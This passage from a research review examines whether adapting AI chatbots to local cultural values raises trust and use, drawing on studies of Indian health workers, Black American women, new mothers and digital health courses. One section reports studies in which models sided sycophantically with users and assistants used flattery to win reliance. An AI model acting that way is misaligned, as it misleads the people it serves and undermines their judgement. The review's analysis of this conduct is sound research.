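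The two explanations lead to different advice for a developer localising a system. If similarity attracts people, every step towards local values should increase reliance, and a competitor that matches those values more closely will have an advantage. If hostility is the problem, the developer need only find and correct answers that local people find insulting or dismissive. For example, a health worker's chatbot should not call a family backward for consulting its elders, but it doesn't have to agree that the elders should decide. One system that avoids such answers might then serve many countries.

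Aversion would also make it riskier to match an AI to the majority's values. Suppose 70% of a country's people hold one set of values and 30% hold opposing ones, and an AI that seems hostile loses 28% of its influence, as in the bias-warning experiment. If people follow a matched AI no more than a neutral one, matching the majority lowers the AI's average influence by about 8%, because the minority now finds it hostile. If a match also raises influence among the majority by 28%, average influence rises by about 11%.

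Developers don't fully control whether people see their system as hostile. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings worked without any change to the model, so a politician who convinces people that a national AI serves the government's supporters could undo much of what localisation gained.

### From American parties to national cultures

Differences between American parties are an imperfect substitute for differences between countries. Democrats and Republicans compete for power over each other, so an AI that favours one party can seem like an opponent to supporters of the other. A Kenyan who gets advice that reflects American ideas about family life may find it odd or useless, but has less reason to think anyone is working against her. So the 28% loss probably overstates the effect of an ordinary cultural mismatch. It may be a better estimate when the two countries are rivals, as when a Taiwanese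 user asks a Chinese model about politics.

People also recognise party politics easily. Most Americans can guess which way Fox News leans, but few users could tell whether an answer about caring for a parent reflects Protestant European values. People can't be put off by a difference they don't notice, although the advice may suit them badly.

The political experiments may understate the importance of culture in one respect. They used questions of fact, such as whether a headline was true, and shared values are a poor guide to those. Cultural differences often concern what a person ought to do, as in the kidney dilemmas. On such questions, people who agree on the facts can still give different advice because their priorities differ.

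In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing national culture. They asked 149 people in India and the US to write short texts, for example about a favourite food or holiday, while OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested completions for their sentences. They measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI.

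Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's values, such as how important it rated family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. One group saw the chart before answering the same questions themselves, another saw it after, and a third saw the AI's answers next to their own.

On average, these three groups relied on the AI about 20% less than people who saw no chart. Only the first group's reduction, from 36% of the text to 24%, was statistically significant. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis appears to have treated each person's two texts as independent. People who saw the AI's values compared directly with their own did not rely on it less than people who saw only the AI's values.

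In the first group, reliance fell in both countries, from 51% to 36% among Indians and from 22% to 11% among Americans, with about 20 people from each country. Tao and colleagues found that general models' values resemble those of English-speaking countries, so if people were mainly drawn to similar values, Americans might have relied on the AI more after seeing the chart. The chart may instead have reminded everyone that the AI had a point of view, and encouraged them to write more in their own words. It did not change the suggestions, most of which were unrelated to the values on the chart.

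Among people who saw a chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mainly because of differences on social questions. Supporters of localisation would predict this. But the researchers measured people's values without varying them, and they did not adjust for country. Any difference between Indians and Americans that affected both their values and their reliance could have produced the same pattern.

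Across the whole experiment, 44% of the text that Indians submitted came from the AI, compared with 18% for Americans. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o's values were closer to the Americans'. If so, the group whose values were further from the AI's relied on it about two and a half times as much.

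## Whether the extra trust tracks how reliable the AI is

Many experiments on like-minded AI used questions with no agreed right answer, such as who should get a kidney, so they can't show whether people who followed the like-minded system chose better. To find out whether extra trust helps, researchers need to test a system that is sometimes wrong on questions with known answers. They can then see whether a change that raises trust leads people to follow more of the right advice, more of the wrong advice, or both.

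The study of health workers in rural India comes closest to testing this in a local population, but it varied the chatbot's voice rather than its priorities.

### One chatbot in four voices

Wadhwa and colleagues worked with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan in August 2024, none of whom had used a chatbot built on a large language model. Besides the plain robot and Radhika, the local peer, they wrote two other versions of their WhatsApp chatbot. One quoted what nearby colleagues do, for example that 84% of ASHAs in the worker's block (a subdivision of a district) give the BCG vaccine at birth. The other carried the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines. Five other ASHAs looked at the versions beforehand, and all recognised who was supposed to be speaking.

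Each worker first compared the versions in pairs and picked the one she preferred from each. Then she read four short exchanges, one in each voice, and said whether she would follow the advice. Two of the questions were routine, such as when to vaccinate. The other two were ambiguous, meaning that official guidance exists but is hard to carry out, as with the family that resists a hospital birth. About half of the advice was wrong.

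| Voice | Times preferred, of 61 | Right routine advice followed | Wrong routine advice followed | Right ambiguous advice followed | Wrong ambiguous advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral robot | 22 | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| Colleagues in the block | 36 | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| Radhika | 53 | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 11 | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

(The paper calls the share of right advice followed "appropriate trust".)

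The more the workers liked a version, the more of its wrong advice they accepted, though the robot and the block version barely differed on routine questions. They followed wrong advice almost every time from Radhika's version, their favorite by a wide margin, and almost never from the department's, their least favorite. The calibration scores on routine questions were 0.81 for the department, 0.26 for the robot and −0.15 for Radhika.

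The workers had good reasons to like Radhika. Many call another ASHA before calling a supervisor, who may be kilometres away. One recalled a supervisor scolding her in front of 15 colleagues for entering 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. Another said she could ask a peer about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged.

But the same ease made some of them less careful. One said of a routine answer that she "didn't stop to think". Another read the chatbot's false advice that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of this rule, but she read in the same answer that an ASHA from her own health centre had advised the same thing, so she assumed it was an update she had missed. The department's formal style made one worker slow down and compare the advice with the answer she already knew, and she noticed the mistake.

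### Willingness to follow and ability to tell

A low calibration score can have two causes. A worker may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or she may have some ability to do so but accept nearly all of it anyway. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

Suppose a worker follows a piece of advice if it seems plausible enough to her, meaning that its plausibility is above some threshold. The plausibility of right advice follows one bell curve, and that of wrong advice follows another with a different average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and a second number, c, gives the position of the threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses d′ for people who work with automated aids.

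d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If d′ is 0, the worker can't tell right advice from wrong. If it is negative, wrong advice seems more plausible to her than right advice. She leans towards following advice if c is negative and towards rejecting it if c is positive.

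The calibration score depends on both how well someone tells right advice from wrong (d′) and how readily she follows advice in general (c, which is lower when she follows more). Someone with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 follows 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, and the difference gives her a score of 0.38. If a friendlier voice lowers her c to −1, she follows 93% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice. Her score drops to 0.24, even though she can still tell right advice from wrong as well as before.

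| Voice | d′, routine | c, routine | d′, ambiguous | c, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral robot | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Colleagues in the block | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Radhika | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Health department | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

(At 100%, z is infinite. For Radhika on ambiguous questions, the table therefore uses the correction in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which adds 0.5 to the number of cases counted and 1 to the total. Applied to every cell, it would lower the department's d′ to about 2.4 and leave the pattern unchanged.)

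The department's voice made workers better at telling right advice from wrong, not just warier. They accepted 90% of the right routine advice and 9% of the wrong. If they had become stricter but no better at telling the two apart than they were with the robot, accepting only 9% of the wrong advice would have meant accepting only about 29% of the right advice.

Radhika's voice clearly made workers more willing to follow advice, and it may also have made them worse at judging it. If workers had told right advice from wrong as well as they did with the robot (the same d′), accepting 90% of the wrong routine advice would have meant accepting about 98% of the right advice, or nearly all of the 12 correct answers they saw. They accepted nine, so the evidence that they judged routine advice worse rests on about three refusals. The ambiguous questions add little, because workers said yes to Radhika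 31 times out of 32, and a single refusal can't show how well they told right advice from wrong.

People are often poor judges of AI advice even without a persona. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, of only about 0.4. Unlike the health workers, these people relied on AI too little overall. Decisions were more accurate when a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person settled disagreements. With that method, nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI, so its voice can't influence them.

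### How firm the Rajasthan result is

Each percentage in the study is based on only 11 to 21 decisions. The next table shows the counts implied by the percentages for wrong advice, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Voice | Wrong routine advice followed | 95% interval | Wrong ambiguous advice followed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral robot | 10 of 18 | 34–75% | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| Colleagues in the block | 8 of 14 | 33–79% | 12 of 15 | 55–93% |
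| Radhika | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 16 of 16 | 81–100% |
| Health department | 1 of 11 | 2–38% | 1 of 14 | 1–31% |

The intervals for Radhika and the department are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Both also differ from the robot. Exact tests comparing Radhika with the robot give p-values of about 0.03 for routine questions and 0.002 for ambiguous ones. The same tests comparing the department with the robot give about 0.02 for routine questions and 0.01 for ambiguous ones.

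The effect on discernment is less certain. On routine questions, the 95% interval for Radhika's calibration score runs from about −0.44 to 0.11, which is too wide to show that workers preferred her wrong advice to her right advice. Across both kinds of question, her d′ is about 1.3 lower than the robot's, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.4. The department's is about 1.7 higher, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.8. These calculations treat all 244 decisions as independent, although each worker made four.

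The paper's regression is of little use for the ambiguous questions. The paper reports the same coefficients for them as for the routine questions, and only the counts from the routine questions produce those coefficients.

The study also used just five questions of each kind, and the researchers did not balance them perfectly across the voices. If an especially tempting wrong answer came up more often with Radhika, it would have made her look worse. Each worker judged a given voice only once, so the scores describe the group and can't show how well any one worker judges advice.

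The workers read static mock-ups instead of using a working chatbot, and told a researcher whether they would follow the advice. Their answers are closer to a measure of reliance than a trust questionnaire, but don't show whether they would act on the advice. Wadhwa and colleagues chose mock-ups so that only the voice would differ, since a live model might have worded its answers differently each time. They expect the effects could change with longer use. Workers might grow closer to Radhika or tire of her, and the official style might stop making them pause once they got used to it.

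The design also made mistakes much more common than they would be in a good chatbot. If a chatbot gave 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, workers who behaved as they did in the study would follow about 47 of those 50 if they came from Radhika, 27 if they came from the robot and 4 if they came from the department.

Another problem is that the voices made slightly different claims. In the hospital birth case, Radhika's version was that an ASHA at the worker's health centre had stopped counselling when the family resisted. That could easily be true, and the worker cannot check it. The department's version was that, under official guidelines, ASHAs should not insist. That is false, and the worker learned those guidelines in training. So the department's voice may have helped because it reminded workers of guidelines they could check the advice against. If so, it would protect them much less on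 questions their training did not cover, and official backing might even make a mistake there more convincing.

Localisation produced both the best and the worst results in the study, depending on which local source the chatbot imitated, so the result is not a general argument against local voices. The Rajasthan Health Department is as much a part of these women's working lives as Radhika is, and following official guidance is also a local norm. A developer who chose a version by asking the workers which they liked would have picked the one whose mistakes they were most likely to follow.

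### Agreeing with the user

An AI can also win trust by siding with whatever its user already thinks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models do this when people describe their own behaviour. The models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

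The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US to test how this agreement affects users. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said, as the forum had, that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

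People who got the agreeable replies felt more certain that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of letters by people who had read the critical reply, compared with 50% of letters by those who had read the agreeable one.

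Yet people trusted the agreeable models more. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, trust in the models' competence was 6% to 8% higher, trust in their integrity was 6% to 9% higher, and people rated themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. The increase in trust in competence is the hardest to justify, because agreeing with someone is not evidence of competence. Participants often called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair" when the models were only repeating the participants' own views.

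In every imagined dispute, the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. By that standard, the agreeable reply was always bad advice, and people trusted its source more. But the experiments included no disputes in which the user was clearly in the right, so they can't provide a calibration score. In the real conflicts, no outsider judged who was at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the chatbot that supported them did no harm.

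The experiments also can't show whether agreement raised trust or criticism lowered it, because they had no neutral condition. The researchers tried to write neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. This is a problem for developers who hope to avoid sycophancy by having the AI neither agree nor disagree.

Agreeing with a user is different from sharing her community's values, and in the imagined disputes the two conflicted. The reply that reflected the community's judgement told the user she was wrong, and people trusted it less. Reddit users are not a national culture, but the same conflict would arise in a village, because a chatbot that held the village's values would sometimes have to tell a woman that she had treated her sister badly.

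This makes users' trust a risky measure of whether localisation has worked. A developer who adjusts a model until local users rate it highly may produce one that agrees with each of them, even when they disagree with one another. To check whether the model reflects the community's values, the developer would need to test it on cases where those values conflict with the user's own views.

General distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people from this. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when told it came from an AI, but agreement changed their view of the dispute about as much either way. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right they felt, so the content of the reply mattered more than its tone in these experiments.

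### A warmer manner

Tone seems to matter somewhat more when people are unsure of a fact. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI.

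Warmth raised the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer by almost the same amount whether the answer was wrong or right. The odds roughly doubled when it was wrong (p = 0.030) and rose by a factor of about 1.9 when it was right, though the second effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers, but the study found no clear effect of warmth on overall accuracy.

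Warmth most likely made people more willing to agree with the chatbot without changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. If so, someone who would accept 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones from the neutral chatbot would accept about 85% and 67% from the warm one. Whether that is better overall depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. The effect of warmth may also be larger than the study found, because people rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

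People with more general trust in chatbots showed the same pattern. They were more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and they were no more accurate overall. They were also much less likely to check other websites. The study measured trust after the task, so some of it may reflect how the task went, but these results give little reason to expect that raising trust alone would improve decisions.

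Knowing more about AI seemed to help. People more familiar with terms related to AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do detectably worse when it was right.

### Finding out when the AI was wrong

Sceptics of value matching expect people to stop relying on first impressions once they have seen how a system performs. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants relied on the assistant by then.

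When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learned whether to follow the assistant. They followed it 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. The researchers found no reliable difference between these rates, even though people had talked to the assistant at length and the unhelpful one had been wrong every time.

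People also started out trusting the assistants. They tended to rely on them heavily in early conversations, and less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the assistants' tactic most associated with success.

People found these questions hard, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. A health worker can more easily check advice on vaccination dates, which she learned in training, than advice on the hospital birth. If she follows advice to stop counselling the family and the birth goes well, she may conclude that the advice was good, even though it put the mother at risk. She gets little useful feedback in such cases, so a chatbot's voice or apparent values could influence her for a long time.

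Feedback does not remove that influence altogether. Even after 16 rounds of feedback, the students in Twyman and colleagues' experiment still favoured the human adviser who shared their values. Feedback is probably more likely to limit the harm than to stop users from favouring an adviser that seems to share their values.

### Assistants with opposing views

*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports a large randomised trial from 2025 in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings or none. People performed better with the partisan assistants than with the neutral ones. They were also more engaged and less biased in their evaluations, and the benefits were greater when they encountered views opposed to their own. These results are evidence against the idea that the safest AI has no recognisable values,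 which the earlier evidence might suggest.

People trusted the partisan assistants less than they deserved and the neutral ones more. A developer who chose between them based on trust would have picked the neutral ones, which helped people less.

This trial is important counter-evidence, and it was about 40 times the size of the one in Rajasthan. It shows that giving an AI a definite point of view need not make people's judgement worse. Opposing views increased the benefit but did not create it, so an assistant that shares the user's leanings may also be somewhat better than a neutral one. That fits poorly with the sceptics' case for neutrality. The trial is also a problem for supporters of value matching, because the most useful assistants were not the ones that matched the user.

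Perhaps an obvious slant keeps people alert, while a neutral tone lets them stop thinking. The department's unwelcome voice may likewise have made workers in Rajasthan compare the advice with what they knew. In both studies, people did better with something they liked or trusted less. But discomfort can't be enough on its own. An AI that annoyed people enough would lose their attention, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who thought ChatGPT favoured the other party resisted its accurate arguments.

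The trial measured how well people evaluated information, not how well they distinguished an assistant's right advice from its wrong advice. They may have done better because they thought harder for themselves. That is just as good for many purposes, but the benefit may not extend to a health worker who needs a drug dose and can't work it out herself. A cultural slant is also harder to notice than a party-political one, so it might influence people without putting them on their guard.

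The trial also tested giving people two assistants, one leaning to each side of their own views. This closed the gap between how well people thought the assistants had helped them and how well they had actually done.

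## Whether culturally adapted systems gain more users in practice

Most experiments on shared values are too short to show whether people would choose to use a system in their own lives, or still be using it months later. Field evidence is better for that, but it is worse at showing why people started or kept using a system, because developers who adapt one for real users tend to change its language, content, appearance and backing together.

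The most useful evidence comes from health programmes. Researchers have adapted these programmes for particular communities, recorded what people there thought and, in a few cases, randomly assigned people to an adapted or a standard version.

### A breast-screening chatbot for Black American women

In late 2020, a team at the University of Washington began designing a chatbot to text Black women who were due for a mammogram and help them book one. The local health system's breast cancer screening rate was 61.5% among Black women and 73.3% among white women.

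Marcotte, Langevin and colleagues (2024) describe the early versions of the chatbot in *Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming*. They first showed a rough mock-up to Black women in individual interviews, and 18 of 20 thought a chatbot would be useful for scheduling. They then built a prototype and showed it to nine women in three focus groups. Its persona was called Sesi, which means "sister" in Sotho, a southern African language.

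The focus groups distrusted the persona. One participant said that other communities patronise Black Americans by assuming they know what it is to be African, when "we've never been to Africa". Others doubted that she knew what she was talking about, worried about privacy or asked who had made the app. The team made this mistake even though it included several Black women and had interviewed 21 others first.

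The women did like pictures of people who looked like them, such as a Black mammography technician. They also thought they would use the chatbot if it could book an appointment faster than a phone call, the sort of reason the technology acceptance model would predict.

The team replaced Sesi with Ebony, a name a focus group participant had suggested. The founder of Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for Black women with breast cancer, chose Ebony's picture. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, then tested the new persona on 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 across the US.

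In four versions, the chatbot was named Ebony, was presented as either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and spoke either directly or politely. A fifth version gave the same information with no name, picture or first-person language. Each woman watched an animation of one version, then rated how much she trusted the chatbot and how likely she would be to book a mammogram with it.

| Version | Trust (1 to 5) | Intention to use (1 to 5) |
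|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor | 3.71 | 3.72 |
| Breast cancer survivor | 3.68 | 3.48 |

Women trusted the doctor persona more than the version with no persona (p = 0.04). The survivor persona's advantage over that version was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This is hardly evidence that women trust a doctor more than a peer, because the two personas' ratings differed by only 0.03 points. Trust did not differ significantly across the five versions (p = 0.29), and with several comparisons, the doctor persona's result could easily be due to chance.

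Neither persona significantly raised women's intention to use the chatbot. Langevin and colleagues did find a significant increase when they considered the polite doctor separately (3.84, p = 0.04). But women did not rate the polite versions as noticeably more polite than the direct ones, so it isn't clear what caused the increase.

The experiment also can't show whether cultural matching mattered. Both personas were Black women, and the comparison version had no persona at all, so any extra trust might have come from giving the chatbot a face and a friendlier manner. To find out, the researchers would have needed to include a doctor persona who was not recognisably Black. One participant more or less suggested this test when she said that "Dr. Melissa" would have been just as effective as Dr. Ebony.

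Some women were delighted to see a Black persona, but others thought this one was a stereotype. Of the roughly 190 women who saw each persona, 11 who saw the doctor and five who saw the survivor complained that the name was stereotypical, patronising or otherwise inappropriate. More may have disliked it, because the survey had no question specifically about the name.

Several women also objected when the survivor said that a mammogram had saved her life, because a chatbot can't have had cancer. Radhika also claimed a working life that no chatbot has, but the Rajasthan health workers, who were new to such chatbots, liked her best. Perhaps a peer persona becomes less convincing as people get used to chatbots, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

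Even if the extra trust was real, it would probably have little effect on use. In Langevin and colleagues' statistical model, each additional point of trust went with a 16-percentage-point rise in the probability that a woman would say she was "very likely" to use the chatbot. If trust caused that rise, the doctor's 0.17-point advantage in trust would raise the probability by less than three percentage points. Nobody in the study had a working chatbot to use, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone went for a mammogram.

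### A chatbot for kidney donors

Some people of African ancestry carry variants of the APOL1 gene that are associated with kidney failure. Donating a kidney may be riskier for people with two of these variants, so some transplant centres test for them first. In *Development of a culturally targeted chatbot to inform living kidney donor candidates*, Gordon, Gacki-Smith and colleagues (2024) adapted an existing chatbot, Gia, to explain the test to potential Black donors.

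Researchers gave the chatbot Gia a new avatar, more familiar phrasing and information about how the variants affect Black people. A nine-member advisory board, including a donor, two transplant recipients and community leaders, commented on the drafts. Then 54 people of African ancestry tried the chatbot for eight minutes and discussed it in focus groups. Afterwards, 82% agreed that it was trustworthy, and the same percentage agreed that it was neutral and unbiased. 63% agreed that the materials were culturally sensitive to ethnic minority communities.

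Some changes had little to do with appearance. Gia originally made it optional to read how long doctors had known about APOL1. The advisory board asked the team to show this answer to everyone, in case the chatbot seemed to be hiding something. Participants also wanted Gia to inform people without persuading them to take the test or donate. These requests concern the chatbot's priorities, so they come closer to values than a new avatar does. But people in many places want an adviser to be open and not to push them, so the requests support the sceptics' case for a neutral adviser at least as well as they support value localisation.

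Participants also disliked comparisons between Black and white people's health, which they thought carried a stigma. The team responded by explaining that the variants evolved in sub-Saharan Africa as protection against sleeping sickness. In the breast-screening focus groups, by contrast, women asked for more information about cancer in Black women. A developer who assumed that Black Americans in general shared either preference would have misjudged what participants in the other project wanted.

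Gordon and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate an unadapted Gia, so the share who found the chatbot trustworthy, 82%, might have been just as high without the adaptation. They also did not measure uptake, and their participants were past donors, transplant recipients and community members rather than people deciding whether to donate. The study shows that a careful team can make a chatbot that its intended community finds acceptable, which the story of Sesi suggests is not easy.

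### Rosie, a chatbot for new mothers

Rosie is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and babies. Its developers followed people's use of it over several months, after starting with focus groups of 30 pregnant women and new mothers of colour in the US. In *Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers* (Norell, Channell Doig and colleagues, 2026), the women describe problems that most mothers anywhere might share: they often struggled to tell whether a problem needed a doctor, and searching the web could make them more anxious.

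In an early trial, reported in *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, 15 women received the app and 14 others received monthly children's books. In 2025, the developers ran a similar three-month trial of a Spanish version. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 30 mothers, half of whom received the chatbot and half of whom received books.

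Ten of the 15 mothers with Rosie said they had used its question feature at least once a week, and one said she had never used it. The median user asked 27 questions in three months. Those who rated the answers put their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5.

However, the researchers paid the women 50 cents for each health question, up to $50, and promised a set of children's books to the most active users. The women still asked fewer questions as the trial went on, and unpaid users would probably not be more persistent.

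The trial found no significant differences between the groups in depression, anxiety, stress, emergency visits or attendance at babies' recommended check-ups. The mothers with Rosie had attended a median of 52% of these check-ups, compared with 94% for the mothers with books, but the study was far too small to establish whether Rosie affected any of these outcomes.

Rosie's developers adapted it mostly through language. They drew on 122 health websites, about half of them written in Spanish and the rest translated, and chose a neutral Spanish that people from different countries could follow. Having a chatbot in Spanish could well determine whether a mother who reads only Spanish uses one at all. But the comparison group had no chatbot, so the trial can't show whether women used Rosie more than they would have used a general model in Spanish, or whether its values affected their use.

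### What happens to dropout

A larger body of research covers digital health programmes that are not chatbots. Most are online courses that teach people to manage depression, anxiety or insomnia over several weeks. They are useful here because many people drop out and researchers can record how many finish.

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions. *Cultural adaptation of internet- and mobile-based interventions for mental disorders* (Spanhel and colleagues, 2021) covered 55 studies and found no association between how extensively developers had adapted a programme and how much of it people completed. The results varied widely. In one trial of an adapted depression programme, 64% finished, compared with 74% in a trial of the original. In a trial of an adapted programme for suicidal thoughts, 80% finished, compared with 22% for the original.

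Neither comparison shows the effect of the adaptation, because the adapted and original programmes were in separate trials with different people. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* reports that none of the 55 studies compared an adapted programme directly with its original.

A meta-analysis of 13 randomised trials by Balci and colleagues, *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions might not be worth the effort*, also found little benefit. The adapted programmes did no better than whatever the control groups received, except for a long-term benefit for physical activity. Nine of the 13 trials had changed only surface features, such as language. These results concern health rather than use, but Balci and colleagues point out that even an effective programme helps only if people use it, and that dropout is often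 high among groups such as immigrants.

*Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Tandon, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, is more favourable. It covers 23 randomised trials with 4,656 participants, most of them from outside the Western majority populations that psychologists usually study. Median dropout was about 19%, with a range of 0% to 66%. Tandon and colleagues report that dropout was typically below 11% when developers had worked with the community and changed the content in depth, and as high as 56% when they had made only surface changes.

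The evidence for that pattern, which would favour localisation, is weak. The review compares programmes that differ in the condition they treat, the country and the amount of help from staff. The trials with the best results combined cultural adaptation with human support, and a weekly call from a person could keep people in a programme whatever its content. Dropout reached 87% in one trial of a programme that its developers had repeatedly revised in response to users.

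The review's figures are also inconsistent. Its table, for example, gives a dropout rate of 22% for an insomnia programme for Black women, but its text gives 10.5%. Tandon and colleagues did not attempt a meta-analysis because the trials defined and reported dropout too differently.

### Two direct comparisons

That insomnia programme provides the best evidence that cultural adaptation can keep people using something. According to Boston University, researchers randomly assigned 333 Black women with insomnia to a standard online course, a version adapted for Black women, or general sleep education. Both courses taught cognitive behavioural therapy, which changes the habits and thoughts that keep people awake. The adapted version featured Black sleep experts and acknowledged the circumstances in which some Black women develop insomnia, according to *Tailoring Internet CBT for Insomnia to Black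 Women Found to Increase Therapy Engagement* (Psychiatric News, 2022).

Kurek reports for the medical site Consultant360 that 86 of the 110 women who had the adapted course finished it (78%), compared with 70 of the 108 who had the standard one (65%). A simple test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 25 percentage points, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

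In *Effect of Culturally Tailored, Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia in Black Women*, Zhou, Ritterband and colleagues (2022) found that both courses reduced insomnia more than general education did. Women who finished either course improved by 10.4 points on an insomnia severity scale, compared with 6.2 points for those who didn't. Finishing may have helped them, or women who were already sleeping better may have been more willing to continue.

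Both courses were in English and had the same aim, so translation or a different treatment can't explain the gain. But the adaptation changed who gave the advice and what it said about women's lives, and did not change which goals the advice put first. The women also came from a health study that had been running since 1995, and people who have stayed in one study for decades may be unusually likely to finish a course, whichever version they get.

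A trial with Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany came closer to isolating beliefs and values. *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Step-by-Step, a self-help course for depression that the World Health Organization helped develop. Both versions were in Albanian, and users had commented on the wording, pictures and exercises.

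Only one version was adapted more deeply. In an earlier study, Albanian-speaking immigrants had described suffering as something sent by God or fate that a person must endure. This version therefore used their own expressions for distress and added an exercise that explained the treatment in terms of their understanding of illness. It also asked people to set goals based on how the course might benefit their family or community, because the researchers expected them to think of themselves primarily as members of a group. This last change comes close to adapting the course to people's values, since it appeals to a different reason for getting better.

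The deeper adaptation made no visible difference to how many people kept using the system. Of 222 participants, five with one version and six with the other completed at least three of the five sessions. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference is about one percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly six points either side. It is therefore very unlikely that the deeper adaptation raised retention by 20 percentage points, as a developer might have hoped, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling from 5% to 10%.

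So few people stayed that the adaptation had little chance to show a benefit. Most of the changes were in the introduction, yet around 95% of participants left before the end of the third session. Trials of Step-by-Step had gone much better in Lebanon, where trained helpers contacted each user every week, whereas helpers in this trial only replied when users wrote to them. The lack of weekly contact may explain more of the dropout than the text does, although the two populations also differed.

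The trial also shows that it can be hard to attract users even when their community approves of a project. The team advertised on social media and diaspora television, visited a mosque, worked with Albanian associations and doctors, held weekly video meetings and paid community members to promote the project. People at community events were positive about it, but the researchers still fell well short of the 320 participants they needed.

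None of these trials changed only an AI system's values and then measured how long people kept using it. The Albanian trial came closest, but it tested Step-by-Step, which is a fixed course with illustrated characters. A chatbot that can respond to each user might benefit more from deep adaptation, or might need it less because users can explain their own circumstances.

### Eight AI systems in regular use

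In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied what adaptation involves in deployed systems with thousands of users. They looked at eight non-profit projects in seven countries and 18 languages, interviewed ten AI developers and seven specialists in fields such as medicine and farming, and checked the interviews against published documents.

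| Project | Field | Scale | Launched | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | Health | About 350,000 women | 2023 | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria |
| FarmerChat | Agriculture | About 15,000 farmers | 2023 | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria |
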